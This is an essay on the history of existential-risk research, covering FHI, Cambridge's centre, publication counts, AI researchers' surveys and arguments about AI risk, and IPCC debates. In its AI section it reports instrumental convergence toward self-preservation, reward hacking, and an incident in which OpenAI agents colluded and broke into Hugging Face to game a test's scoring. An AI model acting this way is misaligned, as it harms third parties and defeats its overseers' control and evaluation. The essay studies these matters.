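Even in its lean years, FHI managed to work on its main subject. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risk, and Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Some of the researchers also found ways to discuss extinction in ordinary journals.

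In a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Risk Research*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked how far anyone should trust a very small probability, such as the one physicists had calculated for a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. The calculation behind such a figure may itself contain a mistake.

Suppose physicists put the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, and that 1 in every 1,000 such calculations has a serious flaw. Suppose that if this one is flawed, the real chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 10 million to the total risk (1/1,000 × 1/10,000), a hundred times the physicists' figure. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the physicists are wrong. To reduce it, they would need to check the argument in independent ways, because making the calculated number smaller would hardly help.

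Another 2010 paper, by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom in *Risk Analysis*, described an "anthropic shadow" over the historical record. Nobody can find evidence of a past catastrophe that killed their own ancestors, because they would not be there to look. The Earth's past therefore tends to look safer than it was, and geologists who use that record to estimate the rate of the very largest impacts may underestimate it.

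Referees could check this kind of reasoning without sharing anyone's hopes for posthumanity. Like the manuscripts that did best in the journal records, the papers set something unusual within a familiar literature. But they were about how to estimate risks and did not show that any particular risk was large.

### Cambridge begins with famous names

Martin Rees, Astronomer Royal since 1995, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He put the chance that civilisation would survive the next hundred years at about 50%. Beard and Torres think this figure has little scientific value, but say the book drew public and scholarly attention to the subject.

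The book did Rees no visible harm, and two years later he became president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Unlike Sagan, Rees did not time his book to influence an arms race, and he was not promoting a single policy. His estimate was a personal judgement with no model behind it, so critics had less to attack than they had in the TTAPS calculation.

In 2012 Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype and who provided the early money. Price held the university's Bertrand Russell professorship, and he and Rees gave the centre a standing that Bostrom's small group had lacked in 2005. Price also wrote about the "reputation trap", which a professor at the top of his discipline can risk more safely than most academics because he no longer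 depends on hiring committees.

The centre also drew on Oxford's experience. Its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was FHI's administrator and took the post while still working at Oxford. According to Sandberg, he was able to work on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge.

Cambridge's researchers came from a wider range of disciplines. Six of them published a framework for classifying global catastrophic risks in 2018, and that group included an ecologist, a conservation biologist, a geneticist, a specialist in disaster law and Rees. FHI belonged to a philosophy faculty, and Sandberg says it was nearly impossible for the institute to appoint senior people from other disciplines. He also says the faculty's insistence on conventional academic backgrounds blocked some candidates from under-represented groups.

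### Beard and Torres's three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three "waves", each with its own values and methods.

The first wave of existential risk research began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Its researchers wanted humanity to reach a posthuman future and fill the universe with as much well-being as possible. They mostly studied each danger separately, tracing it from its cause to the final disaster so that people could interrupt it. They also used arguments about observers, such as the anthropic shadow.

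The second wave came after 2009 with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Members of this wave did not have to be transhumanists. They compared causes by expected value, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people might yet live if humanity survived for another 10 million years. On that figure, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 500 million lives. Critics reply that an argument is probably flawed if it makes such a tiny change outweigh almost everything else. Beard and Torres think the second wave's greatest contribution to the field may have been its money and people.

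The third wave came from researchers in fields such as ecology and disaster studies. They focus more on why societies are vulnerable than on the event that strikes them. A volcanic eruption, for example, becomes a global catastrophe only if its ash reaches many countries, harvests fail and governments cannot feed people. Third-wave researchers have no agreed ethical theory, and some reject the aim of maximising future value.

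In a third-wave argument about universities, the lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann distinguishes "sexy" risks, such as asteroids and AI, from "unsexy" ones, such as soil erosion and overpopulation. Sexy risks strike suddenly, and it is easy to tell which disciplines should study them. Unsexy risks build up slowly and need many disciplines at once, which does not suit the way research centres organise and fund their work. Kuhlemann campaigns on population, so she has a cause to promote, but her point about disciplines does not depend on it.

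Beard and Torres admit that the waves are not cohesive groups, that many researchers have moved between them, and that later waves did not replace earlier ones. These are large concessions because Beard and Torres describe the waves as paradigms in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense, and Kuhn was best known for arguing that a new paradigm overthrows the old one.

The waves also overlap in time, since the earliest third-wave paper they discuss appeared in 2014, a year before the second wave's main definition of existential risk. They list the Cambridge centre among those that effective altruists helped to found, but also use its work as a leading example of the third wave. Their discussion of the third wave covers a 2020 paper by three researchers with FHI connections, including Sandberg. It also covers Torres's own research on people who might want to destroy the world, so the scheme is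 partly a participant's view of where the field ought to go.

The waves are more useful as a description of three sets of ideas than as a history. They explain why researchers who all use the term "existential risk" can disagree about whether it includes soil erosion.

### Dung beetles and the claim of neglect

Researchers in the new field often said that academics had neglected the subject. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) illustrated this with a chart of the number of papers in the Scopus database on dung beetles, *Star Trek*, zinc oxalate and human extinction. There were about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction.

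Others have repeated the exercise. An online post from 2019, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, used Google Scholar. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, used Scopus and JSTOR, a database mainly of humanities and social science research.

| Database and date of search | Dung beetles | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Scopus, August 2012 | about 900 | fewer than 50 |
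| Google Scholar, February 2019 (work since 2018 only) | 1,830 | 449 |
| Scopus, March 2020 | 2,103 | 100 |
| JSTOR, March 2020 | not given | 66,809 |

Scopus and JSTOR each returned only a little over 100 results for "existential risk". *Endgame Philosophy* argues, based on the number of JSTOR results for "human extinction", that a huge literature already existed and that Bostrom missed it because he was too attached to his own terms.

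The JSTOR figure of 66,809 cannot support this argument. A standard Scopus search covers titles, abstracts and keywords, so it mostly finds papers about the topic, while JSTOR searches the full text and finds anything that mentions the words. The JSTOR search also seems to have counted documents in which "human" and "extinction" appear separately, which would include an article on the extinction of wolves that mentions human settlements. JSTOR gave 134,089 results for "extinction" alone, so if the search had counted only the exact phrase, half of the documents that mention extinction would have to contain "human extinction". In Scopus the proportion was less than one in a thousand.

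The count for "existential risk" measures only how many researchers had adopted Bostrom's vocabulary. It would leave out a physicist who studied nuclear winter in 1985 and most people who search for asteroids. Bostrom concedes in a note that a great deal of academic work bears on individual existential risks. His claim of neglect holds for the study of human extinction as a subject in itself, but not for all of the dangers that might cause extinction.

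*Endgame Philosophy* makes a better argument about genocide, a term with 7,166 results in Scopus. Bostrom's definition excludes genocides because humanity as a whole survives them, and in 2002 he described even the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter calls this callous and says that researchers on existential risk ignore what scholars of genocide and Indigenous peoples know about surviving the destruction of a society. Excluding genocide from a definition need not imply that it matters less, but Bostrom's phrase made it easy to think he believed so. The complaint about ignored scholarship holds under any definition of existential risk.

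The founding of the two centres did little to narrow the gap between the amount of research on human extinction and the amount on dung beetles. Between 2012 and 2020 the Scopus counts for both at least doubled, and the count for dung beetles stayed about twenty times as high. The term "existential risk" spread faster, judging by Sundaram and Mani's larger Scopus count a few years later.

We can't conclude from these counts that academics were wrong to study dung beetles more than human extinction. According to the 2019 post, a student who wants to study dung beetles can set some traps in a nearby park, while a student of human extinction will find few courses, lists of open questions or reliable methods. Bostrom also blames the lack of ready-made methods, and adds that people find it hard to think clearly about the end of humanity.

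Bostrom feared that new funding would go mainly to minor risks that established disciplines already knew how to study, rather than to more important ones such as machine superintelligence.

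## How AI researchers came to discuss catastrophic AI risk, 2009 to 2026

At first, few AI researchers worried about machine superintelligence, the risk that Bostrom feared funders would overlook. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term effects. The panel doubted that AI would ever get out of control. In September 2026 Horvitz co-signed a paper that treated losing control of AI as a serious possibility within a few years.

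### The panel of 2009

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the panel's 25 members. They included Andrew Ng, who later became one of the best-known critics of worrying about superintelligence, and Sheila McIlraith, who co-signed the 2026 paper with Horvitz. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

An AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. The panel's interim report, by Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The members also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One subgroup suggested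 telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

The interim report gives few reasons for this confidence. The clearest is that AI had progressed steadily, at a pace that researchers themselves found somewhat disappointing. This was a fair reason to think superintelligence was a long way off, since computers in 2009 were still poor at recognising objects in photographs. But slow progress was not evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence once someone had built it.

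Horvitz and Selman also distanced AI research from the radical views, which they attributed to lay people, novelists and futurists, and they mentioned a forthcoming film. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his later slides for the Future of Life Institute, Selman recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and that researchers found them "too alarmist". Even so, the panel wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

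### Outside the universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, was the most persistent of the outsiders. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It was funded by private donations and published much of its thinking on blogs.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself and to acquire resources. A chess-playing machine, for example, will win more games if nobody unplugs it and if it gets more computing power. The argument became central to the field, and Bostrom later called the idea "instrumental convergence".

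Few computer science departments would have hosted such work, but the outsiders had not tried very hard to get in. Yudkowsky had no degree and seldom submitted papers to the main AI conferences, so the outsiders' absence from the proceedings does not show that referees were prejudiced. He did have a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Ćirković edited for an academic publisher. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google also discussed Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's ideas in the 2009 edition of their AI textbook, which most students of the subject used.

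### Mars, missing content and the fear of another winter

By 2015 Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem was too distant and that nobody could do anything useful about it yet.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that publishes a report every five years, took a similar view in its first report in 2016. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the project back to the 2009 panel. The report's seventeen authors, five of whom had sat on that panel, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Few people who worried about superintelligence had called it imminent, so the two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested.

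The AI100 report also warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI's development. Researchers had reason to be nervous, because their field had lost its funding before, in periods they call "AI winters". Britain cut its support after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and funding fell sharply again in the late 1980s. Those winters followed exaggerated promises rather than warnings of danger, but talk of superintelligence worried researchers partly because it sounded like another such promise.

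Russell became the main academic voice on the other side. When critics said the risk was too distant to worry about, he asked whether people would ignore an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years. He also answered the comparison to overpopulation on Mars, saying that AI development was more like a project to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. The asteroid comparison assumes that the danger is known to exist, which was the point in dispute. His Mars comparison is stronger because companies were trying to build machines with general intelligence.

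On funding, Russell pointed to nuclear power, which lost public support because of accidents rather than because engineers had worried about accidents.

The complaint that the subject had no technical content was the hardest to answer by argument, so Russell and his colleagues produced technical work. In the 2016 paper *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell asked when a machine would let a person switch it off.

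1. A robot is considering an action whose value to its owner is U. The robot does not know U, but the owner does.

2. If the robot simply acts, the expected value is E[U]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0.

3. The robot can also wait and let the owner decide. The owner will allow the action only if U is positive, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never lower than the value of acting or of switching off.

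Suppose U, the value to the owner of the robot's action, is equally likely to be +10 or −8. Acting is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0, but letting the owner decide is worth 5, because the owner will switch the robot off if U is −8. So the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot is certain what its owner wants, and it gets weaker if the owner often makes mistakes. The result was modest and depended on strong assumptions, but referees could check it.

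### From Bostrom's book to conference papers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. He argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that its makers might not get a second chance if they chose the goal badly. Elon Musk recommended the book within weeks. Stephen Hawking had already warned about AI in a newspaper article he wrote with Russell and two physicists.

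In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and their critics together in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", a goal mild enough for nearly anyone to sign. Elon Musk promised 10 million dollars for such research. By July the institute had received about 300 applications and awarded roughly 7 million dollars to 37 projects, some of it from Open Philanthropy.

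The winners included at least four members of the 2009 panel: Thomas Dietterich, David Parkes, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. Many projects were on topics that computer science departments already understood, such as getting a system to explain its decisions or detect unfamiliar inputs. A researcher could take the money without believing in superintelligence, and colleagues had no reason to find the work embarrassing.

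*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, made the subject easier still for other researchers to judge. It used the example of a cleaning robot to describe five ways a machine could cause an accident. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to (a side effect), or cover up a mess so that it no longer saw any dirt (reward hacking). It might stick a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying new methods, or learn its job in an office and then behave dangerously in a factory. Its owner might also not have time to check most of its work.

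"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" avoided relying on extreme scenarios, which made it easy for machine-learning researchers to accept. But its examples of spilt water and broken vases do not establish that AI could kill everyone.

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley the same year, with more than 5 million dollars from Open Philanthropy. Like Price at Cambridge, he was senior enough to risk the reputation trap. Papers on AI safety (research on preventing AI systems from causing harm) began to appear at the main conferences. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind presented a way to train a system using people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Companies later used a version of this method to make chatbots helpful, so safety research also gained commercial value.

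The field was still small. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) called it "nascent" and noted that it had no independent conference, though large conferences now regularly hosted workshops on it. Researchers on fairness in machine learning already had their own conference.

### The 2023 statement

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Geoffrey Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. He left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could speak freely. He no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were decades away.

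On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the leading companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also names Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind as signatories. LeCun did not sign, and called such fears absurd.

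The statement's influence came from who signed it, much as Cambridge's centre got its standing from Rees and Price, because it contained no evidence or argument. But Hinton had become worried because of what the new systems could do, so his signature gave readers some information about the evidence. It was not independent of the other signatures, since the signatories had all seen the same systems and many of them talked to each other.

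### What the surveys found

Surveys make it possible to check whether ordinary AI researchers changed their minds or only began to talk about the subject.

In the early polls, estimates of the risk depended a lot on who was asked. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that human-level AI would be an existential catastrophe, but the 29 from a list of the most-cited AI authors gave only 8%.

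In 2016 Oren Etzioni, another member of the 2009 panel, asked 193 AAAI fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5% said it would take more than 25 years or never happen. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that he had asked only when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

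The best series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group whose leader, Katja Grace, won a small grant in the 2015 round. The group invites people who have published at leading machine-learning venues to take part. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. "High-level machine intelligence" here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

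| Year of survey | Venues | Replies (response rate) | Median chance of disaster | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 (21%) | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 |

In 2016 the disaster question was about "extremely bad" outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, with human extinction as an example. The later figures come from a question about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects humanity to survive under permanent machine rule could therefore give a high number.

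When AI Impacts repeated its 2016 question in 2023, researchers' median estimate of the danger was the same, although Musk, Hawking, Hinton and Bengio had all spoken out in the meantime. Between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, respondents brought their forecasts of when machines would overtake people forward by twelve years. The new systems seem to have prompted that change, while the famous signatures had little visible effect on estimates of the danger. Before 2023, the biggest change was probably in how willing researchers were to discuss the danger in public. No comparable survey exists for 2009, so nobody knows whether the panel's scepticism was typical.

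The median then doubled in 2024, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A small shift in answers can double the median, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave such an answer, depending on the version of the question. In 2024, 51% did across all three versions.

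### Who didn't answer, and how the question was put

Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply. If those who worry about AI were much more likely to take part, the results would overstate how worried researchers are. In the extreme case, where none of the people who didn't reply would have put the risk at 10% or more, only about 4% of everyone invited would hold that view.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods makes a good case that the bias is much smaller than this. The survey invitation does not mention risk. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. And respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%.

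That last result rules out the idea that a few activists produced the headline number. But if people who barely remember thinking about the question give the same answer as those who have studied it, 5% may simply be what a cautious scientist says about something that can't be excluded. AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. It values them mainly as evidence against the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried.

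Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a very similar question to the audience for a public event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was around 50%.

The wording of the question also changes the forecast dates a great deal. According to Portfolio, researchers in the 2024 survey saw an even chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, but they gave 2042 as the date for every task, 56 years earlier. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a larger gap, of about 69 years, in the 2023 survey.

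In a 2025 survey, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their own concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. The response rate was 4%, lower than in any AI Impacts survey. This finding is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a person can think a disaster has a one in ten chance and still worry more about something more likely. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Respondents split evenly on whether AI progress should be faster or slower, at 34% each, but 72% wanted more safety research.

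*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question. The models learned from text that people wrote, probably including reports of these surveys, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

In 2025, Severin Field of the University of Louisville published a survey of 111 AI experts that tested their familiarity with ideas from AI safety. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The experts fell into two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about safety concepts.

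This may mean that many sceptics had rejected arguments they had never read. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, and a researcher can understand that machines might resist being switched off without knowing Bostrom's name for the idea. Theologians know more about the arguments for God than most atheists do, but that doesn't settle whether God exists. A better test would be to teach the concepts to randomly chosen researchers and see whether their opinions changed.

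### The argument in late 2026

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) took up the idea that the 2009 panel had doubted. They argue that AI systems may soon do most AI research, and that the improved systems could then speed it up further. Their co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as Horvitz and McIlraith.

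Whether this would run away depends largely on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the first doubling of effort takes a year.

- If r is 1.5, the doubling makes the AI workforce about 2.8 times as productive (2^1.5). The next doubling needs twice as much work, so it takes about 0.7 years, and progress accelerates.

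- If r is 0.5, the workforce becomes only about 1.4 times as productive. The next doubling takes about 1.4 years, and progress slows down.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. At those values, and with no other obstacle, research would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent this speedup. The 2009 panel had wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, and this one is much more precise, though it relies on a few uncertain measurements.

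In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete a cybersecurity test separately, communicated with one another, and many of them broke into the company Hugging Face. The Czech site SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that outside investigators had concluded the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored and game it. This resembles the reward hacking that Amodei and Olah had illustrated with a cleaning robot ten years earlier. The incident shows that a company can temporarily lose control of its systems, but not that people could lose control permanently, which an existential catastrophe would require.

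Official reports had changed as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired, cites the 1965 essay in which the statistician I. J. Good first described an intelligence explosion. According to Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026), the third AI100 report, in November 2026, concluded that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging".

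Newer polls are weak evidence for the same conclusion. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study to which Field contributed, 20 of 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October. The Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% thought it not at all plausible.

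Ng's objection that the problem is too distant is less convincing now than when he made it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had underestimated it. Todd has long argued that people should take advanced AI seriously, but he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

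The remaining sceptics mostly make other arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that a system's power depends on both its intelligence and what people allow it to do. The Hugging Face attack weakens their argument somewhat, because the agents did things nobody had allowed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, complains that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. She is largely right about extinction itself, because the surveys offer only opinions on it.

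### The research moves into companies

Much of the work moved out of universities as the subject became respectable there. Studying how the most capable systems fail requires access to them, and training one costs far more than a university can pay. Companies produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*. Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and a third author, Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's board.

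AI systems also do a growing part of the research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour by November 2026. A university group without OpenAI's computing power can't work at the same speed or repeat the largest experiments.

The surveys may be missing these people too. AI Impacts finds respondents through papers published at certain venues, where company researchers now publish less than they used to. Some have spoken publicly instead. In 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and DeepMind's Neel Nanda said at least 10%. SMARTmania notes that Palisade found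 its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. One interviewee, DeepMind's Mary Phuong, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

Companies have taken over some of the power that referees and hiring committees used to have over this subject, because they decide which evidence anyone else can see. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on an eleven-week study inside Anthropic. Its main conclusion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), was that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying that competitors could have used it. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion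 complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed people in the field, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

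## Climate extremes, solar geoengineering and dangerous biology, 2006 to 2026

Climate scientists have long had university departments, journals, large public grants and an official body that sums up their evidence for governments, all of which AI safety researchers lacked in 2009. That body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), has published six full assessments since 1990. Nobody looks eccentric for studying climate change, but scientists in the field disagree about how much attention to give the worst outcomes, and for years many of them thought it wrong even to study artificial ways of cooling the planet. Biologists have had a similar argument about whether to stop some of their own experiments.

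### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that climate scientists tend to understate climate change. People who doubt climate change often accuse them of the opposite, exaggerating it to win attention and grants. Brysse and colleagues wrote that scientists admire restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, a bias they called "erring on the side of least drama". It lowers only the frightening forecasts, whereas ordinary timidity would move every forecast towards the average opinion.

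Their best evidence was sea-level rise. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The IPCC had also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The evidence on temperature was weaker, because warming after 1990 stayed in the upper part of the range projected in 2001. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

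Two members of the team also interviewed scientists about particular predictions. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic", and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Participants in the *Crying wolf* experiments expected this kind of blame. An Arctic hole did form in 2011, after an unusually long cold spell in the stratosphere.

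The other case was the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia if it broke up. By the time of the IPCC's 2007 assessment, parts of the ice were changing much faster than models had predicted. The assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100 and stated that its authors had decided not to include any further speeding-up of the ice flow. Some scientists soon published estimates as high as 2 metres. Several IPCC authors told interviewers they had made the best judgement possible with what they knew.

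A post on RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, instead attributes such cases to a preference for quantities over qualitative reasoning. On this account, the IPCC left out the ice flow because nobody could calculate it reliably, and the result happened to be less alarming. To separate the two explanations, historians would need cases in which the effect that nobody could calculate was reassuring. If scientists left those effects out too, that would suggest they preferred numbers rather than feared drama.

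The interviews support Brysse and colleagues to some extent. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than the published ones. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC assessments, thought every report had underemphasized the extreme possibilities. He blamed this partly on industry's attacks on Ben Santer, who had led the chapter that attributed warming to human activity. These are two people's recollections, but they describe a motive, which can't be inferred from sea-level measurements.

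Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, found a bias in the opposite direction. They used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from the six IPCC assessments and ten American and British news outlets. The IPCC's summaries for policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of its technical summaries, and newspapers then leaned further. The summaries stayed within the accepted scientific ranges but tended to stress the higher figures. The political scientist Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC, calls this the first evidence that the IPCC amplifies the science, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*

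Both findings could be true, because Galiani and colleagues compared one document with another, while Brysse and colleagues compared forecasts with what happened. If the technical experts underestimated sea-level rise, a summary that emphasizes the top of their range may still understate it. Scientists may also be more cautious when they calculate than when they and government delegates write for ministers.

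### Which temperatures the IPCC discusses

In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tried to measure neglect of the worst climate outcomes. They counted how often IPCC reports published from 2013 to 2019 mentioned each level of warming, such as "3°C", and compared the counts with the probability of that much warming.

The probabilities were based mainly on the assumption that carbon dioxide would reach 700 parts per million (it was then a little over 410). At that level, warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but received just over 10% of the mentions, and warming of 6°C or more had a probability of 10% but received less than 1%. More than half of the mentions were of 1.5°C.

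The count is crude because it includes every temperature mentioned, not just amounts of warming. In one long report on the effects of climate change, one of the three mentions of 8°C refers to the temperature that suits salmon. False matches are more common at high temperatures, so the true gap may be larger.

The choice of 700 parts per million matters more. Jehn and colleagues also tried 550, roughly the concentration that would result from the policies governments had announced by 2020. They still found too few mentions of high temperatures, but the gap was smaller. They acknowledge that the mentions and the probabilities overlap at about 550 if the count omits the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C, which governments had requested. A good part of the mismatch therefore depends on the carbon dioxide concentration one expects and on whether that report is counted.

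A follow-up study by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues (2022), *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, covered every assessment since 1990. The first four gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2°C. In the sixth, only 14% of mentions of warming were above 2°C, even though most forecasts for 2100 were higher than 2°C. Jehn and colleagues think the likely cause is the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments set targets of 1.5°C and 2°C.

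So the focus shifted when the politics changed, not because scientists had discovered that less warming was coming. This is the pattern the first check is meant to detect. But the IPCC exists to advise governments, so one would expect it to discuss their targets. Readers who commented on an online copy of the study also doubted that research had shifted. They pointed out that most studies of climate damage use a scenario with very high emissions, whatever temperatures the IPCC mentions.

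### "Climate Endgame" and the reply

The same disagreement soon reached a leading journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called catastrophic climate change "a dangerously underexplored topic" and asked whether it could lead to worldwide collapse or even human extinction. Luke Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had co-written both counting studies. His ten co-authors included some of the best-known researchers on the Earth's climate system, among them Johan Rockström and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber. Existential risk researchers alone would probably have found it harder to publish a paper on extinction there.

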